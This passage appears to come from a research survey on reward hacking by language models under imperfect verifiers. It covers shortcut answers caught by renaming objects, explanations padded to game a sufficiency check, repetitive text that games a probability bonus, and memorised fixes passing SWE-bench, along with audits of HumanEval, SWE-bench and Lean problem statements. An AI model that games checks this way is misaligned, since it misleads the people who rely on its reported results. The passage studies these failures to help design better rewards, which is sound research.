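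Helff and colleagues separated the two kinds of answer by renaming the objects and checking the same answer again. For example, train0 might become t1 and its car c1, while colours and other properties stay the same. A rule about red cars still works, but an answer that mentions train0 fails because nothing has that name now. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails after the renaming. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

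Some shortcuts looked like rules. For example, GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, each identified by name. A filter that rejected plain lists would have missed this answer, but the renaming test caught it.

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The next table shows, for several models, the number of shortcuts and the share of the 250 hardest tasks solved with a rule that still held after the renaming.

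| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 tasks | Shortcuts, 250 hardest tasks | Hardest tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 (36.8%) | 184 (73.6%) | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 (8.3%) | 59 (23.6%) | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 (3.2%) | 18 (7.2%) | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 (1.3%) | 7 (2.8%) | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) | 50% |
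| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The usual check counts shortcuts as solutions, so it would have ranked these models wrongly. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% and GPT-5 about 50%.

Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the eight models they class as trained without it produced any. But two of the three OLMo models, which did have RLVR training, produced none either, and the researchers only presume how OpenAI trained its models. GPT-5 nano accounts for about three-quarters of all the shortcuts. A comparison within the OLMo family is more informative, though the numbers are small. OLMo-3 32B produced no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had a longer period of RLVR, produced 13.

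### Training with and without the renaming test

A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B on these tasks for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the usual check and the other using the check after renaming, and recorded both copies' scores on both checks throughout training.

With the usual check as the reward, the score on that check and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The score on the usual check then kept climbing, while the score after renaming levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

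This result resembles that of Re:Form, where training only for verification produced many more passes but few additional strong specifications. In both cases, the model kept its existing ability, and the extra reward came mostly from outputs that passed without doing what the task was meant to require.

Only the check differed between the runs, so the experiment isolates it as the cause. The experiment covers one 7B model, one benchmark and one run for each reward. The renaming test also detects only shortcuts that depend on names. An answer that described each eastbound train by its complete set of properties would pass the test but might explain nothing about other trains. Checking the answer on new trains could reveal such shortcuts.

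### Altering one part of an exact check

A renaming test helps if the designer already suspects that models will use names. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied more generally which faults in a check are harmful. They built a task with an exact score, changed one component of the scoring at a time, and trained a model on each changed version while recording the exact score.

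The task is to explain the decisions of a gate, a program that allows or blocks a software agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role, which gives 124,416 combinations. The researchers can run the gate on all of them to find exactly which features determine a decision. Suppose a gate blocks requests that send secret data to an outside domain and allows all others. For a blocked request, the secret data and the outside domain together guarantee the decision whatever the other eight features are, and neither is enough alone. The paper calls such a set of features a minimal sufficient reason.

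The exact score combines two quantities:

- **Precision:** the share of the features cited in the explanation that belong to some minimal sufficient reason.
- **Recall:** the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason it covers best.

The score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

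One altered check rewards an explanation only for sufficiency, meaning that the features it cites settle the decision. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, just as removing a postcondition from a valid specification leaves it valid. The easiest way to pass is therefore to cite every feature. If the only minimal sufficient reason has three features, an explanation that cites those three and five others gets full marks for sufficiency. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 3/8, so its exact score is 0.55.

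For each reward, the researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps. The model's exact score before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores for one reward, they come from two runs.

| Reward used in training | Fault in the check | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | none | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | ignores unnecessary features | 0.667, 0.639 |
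| Recall only | ignores unnecessary features | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| 5% random errors | misreads some cited features | 0.821 |
| 15% random errors | misreads more of them | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% random errors | misreads many of them | 0.641 |
| Outdated gate | lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | cannot distinguish similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
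| Model judge | a language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

With the sufficiency reward, the model padded its explanations, as predicted. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, but fell in both runs that rewarded the exact score. At the end of one sufficiency run, the model averaged 0.940 on the sufficiency check and 0.667 on the exact score. The explanations did not grow in word count, so a length limit would not have caught the problem.

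### Which faults did harm

When the reward checked only the decision, the model almost always stated the right one, so all the outputs in a group usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. The explanations stayed about as good as before. Explanations can also get worse when nothing rewards them. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a run in which the reward depended only on the final label. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had no real content.

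Random errors did little damage at an error rate of 5% but a lot at 15%. The rate applies to each feature separately, so at 15%, about 80% of explanations with ten features contain at least one error.

The outdated gate and the coarse categories did little or no harm, even though their scores were often wrong. GRPO depends on how outputs compare within a group, and these checks seldom ranked a worse explanation above a better one. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each check made this error on a set of prepared explanations, counting a tie as half an error. The rate was below 5% for the outdated gate and the coarse categories, 21% for sufficiency and 50% for the decision alone. A designer could use this test to screen a reward before training, provided the prepared examples have trusted scores.

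In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, training on sufficiency always gave a lower exact score than training on the exact score itself, and the difference was clear in seven of them. The difference was smaller than in the original runs, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218, and the researchers could not explain why. No model had more than about 4 billion parameters.

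The exact score also has a weakness, because its precision term discourages padding only if most of the features are irrelevant. The researchers also tested the models on real access policies, where citing nearly every feature lowers precision only slightly. The padding model got the highest exact score of any version on these policies, 0.779, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

### Counterexamples

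In some tasks, a model can't easily pass the check with an uninformative output. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained models to disprove false mathematical statements. They made each statement by removing one hypothesis from a known theorem. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote a Python program for each statement to check proposed counterexamples. After filtering, 4,707 statements remained.

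One theorem gives a fourth-degree polynomial as the minimal polynomial of √a + √b, so no polynomial of lower degree has this number as a root. The theorem assumes that none of a, b and ab is a square. The altered statement allows a to be a square. A trained model disproved it over the rational numbers with a = 1 and b = 2. The number is then 1 + √2, which is a root of the second-degree polynomial x² − 2x − 1.

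To pass, a counterexample has to satisfy all the remaining hypotheses and violate the conclusion. Any counterexample that does this proves the statement false, which completes the task. Unlike a specification, a counterexample has no weaker version that still passes. This one is simple, but it is as conclusive as a complicated one would be. Bottman and Oblomkov's bug-finding task has the same property, because an input on which a function fails proves that it has a bug.

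This argument assumes that the checking programs are correct, and many of them rely on heuristics or test only finitely many cases. Zouak and colleagues therefore audited 177 proposed counterexamples from their trained models:

| Verdict of the checking program | Number | Confirmed by the human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 101 | 99 |
| Rejected | 76 | 74 |

Of the two wrongly accepted counterexamples, one satisfied the hypotheses but did not violate the conclusion, and the other described an algebraic object incorrectly. The researchers found no sign that the models had learned to exploit the checks. The audit was small, and one of the paper's authors did all the reviewing. With 2 errors in 101 acceptances, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as about 7%. Even so, the audit is direct evidence from trained models that a fixed check can be hard to game.

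### A side effect of partial credit

Zouak and colleagues also compared two rewards. One gave credit only for violating the conclusion and penalized output that Python could not read. The other added partial credit for satisfying hypotheses and using the right format. The model could decline to answer by writing NONE.

| Response | Reward with partial credit | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
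| Satisfies every hypothesis but does not violate the conclusion | 0.35 | 0 |
| NONE | −0.20 | 0 |

Models trained with and without partial credit had similar success rates on false statements, at 49% and 46% respectively. They differed more on 347 true theorems, which have no counterexamples. In the format used for training, the models trained with partial credit recognized 33% of the theorems as true, compared with 66% for those trained without it. Partial credit had made a failed counterexample worth more than no answer, so the models kept proposing counterexamples. The simpler reward had a smaller drawback, since the model trained with it declined to answer on 10% of the false statements, compared with 2% with partial credit.

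The checks rejected these failed counterexamples, so the fault lay in how the reward combined the checks' results. Tan's reward of 0.1 for compiling carries a similar risk, because compiling is useless by itself.

### Rewards for open-ended text

Outside formal tasks, a check usually covers only part of what makes an answer good, and a bonus meant to cover the rest can be exploited too. In instruction-following tasks, a program can check constraints such as a word limit, but not whether the response is useful. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus for responses to which a reference model assigns high probability, given the request without its constraints. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the trained model produced a lot of it. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

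Rewards for factual accuracy raise the same difficulty, since an answer can be accurate and say very little. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, warn that a reward for precision, the share of an answer's claims that web searches support, leads to shorter and less detailed answers. In their main comparison of rewards, which used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 30.0, but a model judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. The formula may explain why the answers didn't shrink. It divides the number of supported claims by the total number plus one, so a single supported claim scores 0.5 and nine score 0.9. Adding a reward for detail raised the number of supported claims to 38.3 but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because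 many of the extra facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, then filled its answer with facts about immigration law. Rewarding precision together with the judge's preference raised the preference rate to 54.4%, with 29.0 supported claims per answer. Adding a small reward for detail to this combination gave 32.8 supported claims and a rate of 51.8%, but making that reward ten times larger lowered the rate to 45.7%.

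## Audits of tests and formal statements already in use

Tan found the weak and leaky specifications in tasks already in use. Other researchers have audited checks that many developers rely on, mostly to score finished models. They compared the checks' verdicts with human judgement or with a stricter check, looking for wrong work that was accepted and correct work that was rejected.

### Larger test suites

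HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises, gives a model a function's name, its arguments and a short description, then runs tests on the code the model writes. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) presented EvalPlus, a tool that enlarges such test suites automatically. A language model proposes inputs, and a program alters them to produce many more. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but the model's version starts its running maximum at 0. That version passes every test whose list contains a positive number, but for [−3, −1] it returns 0 instead of −1.

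The enlarged suite, HumanEval+, exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), EvalPlus made the benchmark 81 times larger, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, fell by 13.6% to 15.3% on average. If the added tests expect the right outputs, the whole fall comes from wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. A reduced suite, 47 times smaller than HumanEval+, was about as effective, so the choice of inputs matters more than their number. Researchers still use HumanEval+, for example in *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026).

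### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses larger tasks. Each task comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix, while others pass both before and after and detect damage to other features. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

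In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the patches, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

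The reviewers also assessed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR treated this figure as a measure of how much reviewers vary and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a raw rate of 34% would become an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, and the gap was 34.9 points without the adjustment. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would accept about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR summarises the result as roughly half of the passing patches being unfit to merge. The 68% used in the adjustment is uncertain, since a sample of 47 is consistent with a true rate from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

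Maintainers could reject a patch that passed the tests because it did not fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because the code was poorly written. Only the first two reasons mean that the tests accepted a wrong solution. The gap of 24 points therefore overstates how often the tests missed a functional fault, although it is a fair measure of how far the pass rate is from the rate of usable patches. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. GPT-5's code was noticeably worse in style than the Anthropic models' code.

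The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It found some sign that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the analysis included only the leading model at each date.

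Such an audit can show that a gap exists and how common it is in a sample, but not that the models learned to exploit it in training. A model may write an incomplete fix because it misread the issue. To show that the reward was the cause, researchers have to train models with different checks and compare them, as Helff and colleagues did with the renaming test.

### Tests that reject correct patches

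OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, concerns mainly the opposite error. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that the task description did not mention.
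- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request.
- In 5.1%, there were other faults.

One task is to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws class diagrams. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function name the original programmer happened to choose, so a patch that solves the problem under any other function name fails as soon as the tests start. In another task, the described problem is that a function for solving modular equations misses one root. The tests come from a patch that fixed three separate issues, so a correct fix for the one described still fails.

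OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks had no such faults, the overall rate would be about 16%. Choosing tasks this way also made the audit a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because tasks with lenient tests are easier to pass and so were more likely to be left out.

METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. They read 31 failing patches from 27 tasks, and on only one task had a valid patch failed the tests. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The two audits also used different criteria. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular rejected patch deserved to pass. These judgments can differ because a patch can be wrong even if the tests are unfair.

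Overly strict tests also favour models that have memorised the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to the Django release that introduced it. All three models that OpenAI probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce original fixes or task descriptions for some tasks. A pass can then reflect prior access to the answer, much as Tan's models passed by calling a helper function that already contained it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

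OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), covers the 731 public tasks, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and two reviews then examined them. In the first, software agents inspected each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers judged each task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%).

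This audit did count lenient tests, which let an incomplete fix pass. They were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks (about 30) according to the agent review and 9.4% (about 69) according to the engineers. The two reviews found other faults at similar rates, about 23% and 25% of tasks, so they disagreed mostly about whether the tests covered enough. Even the higher figure for lenient tests may be too low, because no one reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal strict tests than lenient ones.

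| Audit | Sample | Judges | Wrong or unusable work that passes | Right work that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 296 patches for 95 tasks | 4 project maintainers | roughly half of passing patches, including poor style | 1 of 27 tasks |
| OpenAI, February | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | at least 6 engineers per task | no rate given | most of the 59.4% with faults |
| OpenAI, July | 731 tasks, with 286 reviewed closely | agents and a researcher; 5 engineers per task | tests too lenient in 4.1% or 9.4% of tasks | most of the other faults, in about 23% or 25% of tasks |

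The rates in the fourth column differ so much partly because METR counted patches and OpenAI counted tasks. A task's tests can cover the requested feature well and still accept a patch that a maintainer would reject.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation. A project's own tests are often too strict because its developers wrote them to confirm one change, not to judge every possible solution.

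### Misstated problems in Lean collections

Collections of Lean problems also contain both kinds of error. If a formal statement is easier than the original problem, a prover can get credit without solving the original. If the statement is false, no prover can prove it. Lean's conventions can cause either error. For example, Lean defines 2 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. This makes the claim that a − b is at least 0 trivially true for all natural numbers, while the claim that (a − b) + b equals a is false whenever b is larger than a.

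Chen and colleagues reported error rates for miniF2F and ProofNet without separating errors that raise a prover's score from errors that lower it.

Errors are harder to find in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, because most of the statements have no known proof. Sometimes the first sign of a mistake is a surprisingly short proof. In late 2025 Joseph Myers, a contributor to the Lean community's chat forum, suggested running an AI prover on the entire collection and reporting its successes, failures and every misstated problem it revealed. Such a run would find statements that are too easy or plainly false, but it would miss any that are wrong and still hard.

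### Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Problem 124 is about sums of powers. Take some bases, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, where d stands for each base in turn. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Then list the powers of each base:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
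- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

Is every sufficiently large whole number a sum of entries from these lists, if each entry can be used only once? For example, 6 is 4 + 1 + 1, with the two 1s from different lists.

In a harder version, the lists start at a higher power, such as 3, 4 and 7 instead of 1, 1 and 1. The bases must then have no common factor, because if they were all even, for instance, every sum would be even.

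On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) asked in the Lean forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether it was a big deal that Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, had proved the conjecture in Lean by itself. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm that the formal statement was right and that nobody had already solved the problem.

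Bloom answered about three hours after the first message. The proof was correct, and Erdős had asked the question, but in two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Erdős had stated that version in two problem collections in 1997. The harder version came from a 1996 paper he wrote with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Li, and the new proof did not appear to apply to it. Bloom compared the difficulty of the easier version to that of a competition problem.

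Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Under this criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of entries from a list of whole numbers if the list starts with 1, never decreases, and has no entry that exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1.

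To apply the criterion, merge the lists of powers into one and take any entry N. For each base d, let dᵐ be the first power that is at least N. The smaller powers of d add up to

1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (N − 1)/(d − 1).

The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the smaller powers of all the bases together add up to at least N − 1. The criterion therefore holds, and every positive whole number is such a sum.

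The same argument fails for the harder version. If the lists of powers of 3, 4 and 7 start at 3, 4 and 7, the argument guarantees a total of only N − 4, and the merged list no longer begins with 1. The missing hypothesis restricted which powers a sum could use, so omitting it weakened the claim, just as removing a postcondition weakens a specification.

The fault predated the translation into Lean. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle on the problem, described the Lean statement as faithful to a strengthened form of the conjecture on the website. The website followed what Erdős had published in 1997. Comparing the Lean statement with its source text would not have revealed the fault. Aristotle worked on the statement it was given, and there is no sign that it looked for an easier version.

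It is unclear which version Erdős intended in 1997. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it. However, the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, which Bloom considers weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now states the two versions as separate theorems. It credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the first and lists the second only as a conjecture.

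Later results avoided this difficulty. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) translated another machine-written Lean proof into ordinary mathematics so that people could read what it established. Sothanaphan describes #728 as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) stated 68 open problems in Lean for a new benchmark. Bloom had chosen them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems, so one misstated problem could account for half of its score.

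### Lean proofs in OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, drawn from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Many come with Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version, or about 156 results if each family has one main result.

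For those results, the Lean proof protects strongly against errors in reasoning. Lean can also list the axioms behind a proof, which reveals any step the author skipped with `sorry`. A person still has to compare the theorem, including its hypotheses and definitions, with the claim in the manuscript.

Definitions are a particular risk in research mathematics. Buzzard noted in Nguyễn's thread that Mathlib contained elliptic curves but not the two quantities that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture equates. Anyone stating the conjecture in Lean would first have to define both, and a mistake in either definition could make the statement trivial or change what it is about. OpenAI's release covers fields such as operator algebras, where authors may also need to write their own definitions.

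None of the early reports describes an independent comparison of the Lean statements with the manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs may contain errors. When it published ten earlier results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company wrote that it had helped formalize the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness, but this assurance from the publisher is not an outside check.

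The first corrections came within a day. According to Techno-Science, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, in some cases to clarify the conditions under which a result holds. Clarifying those conditions changes the claim, so if the manuscript has a Lean proof, someone needs to compare the two again.
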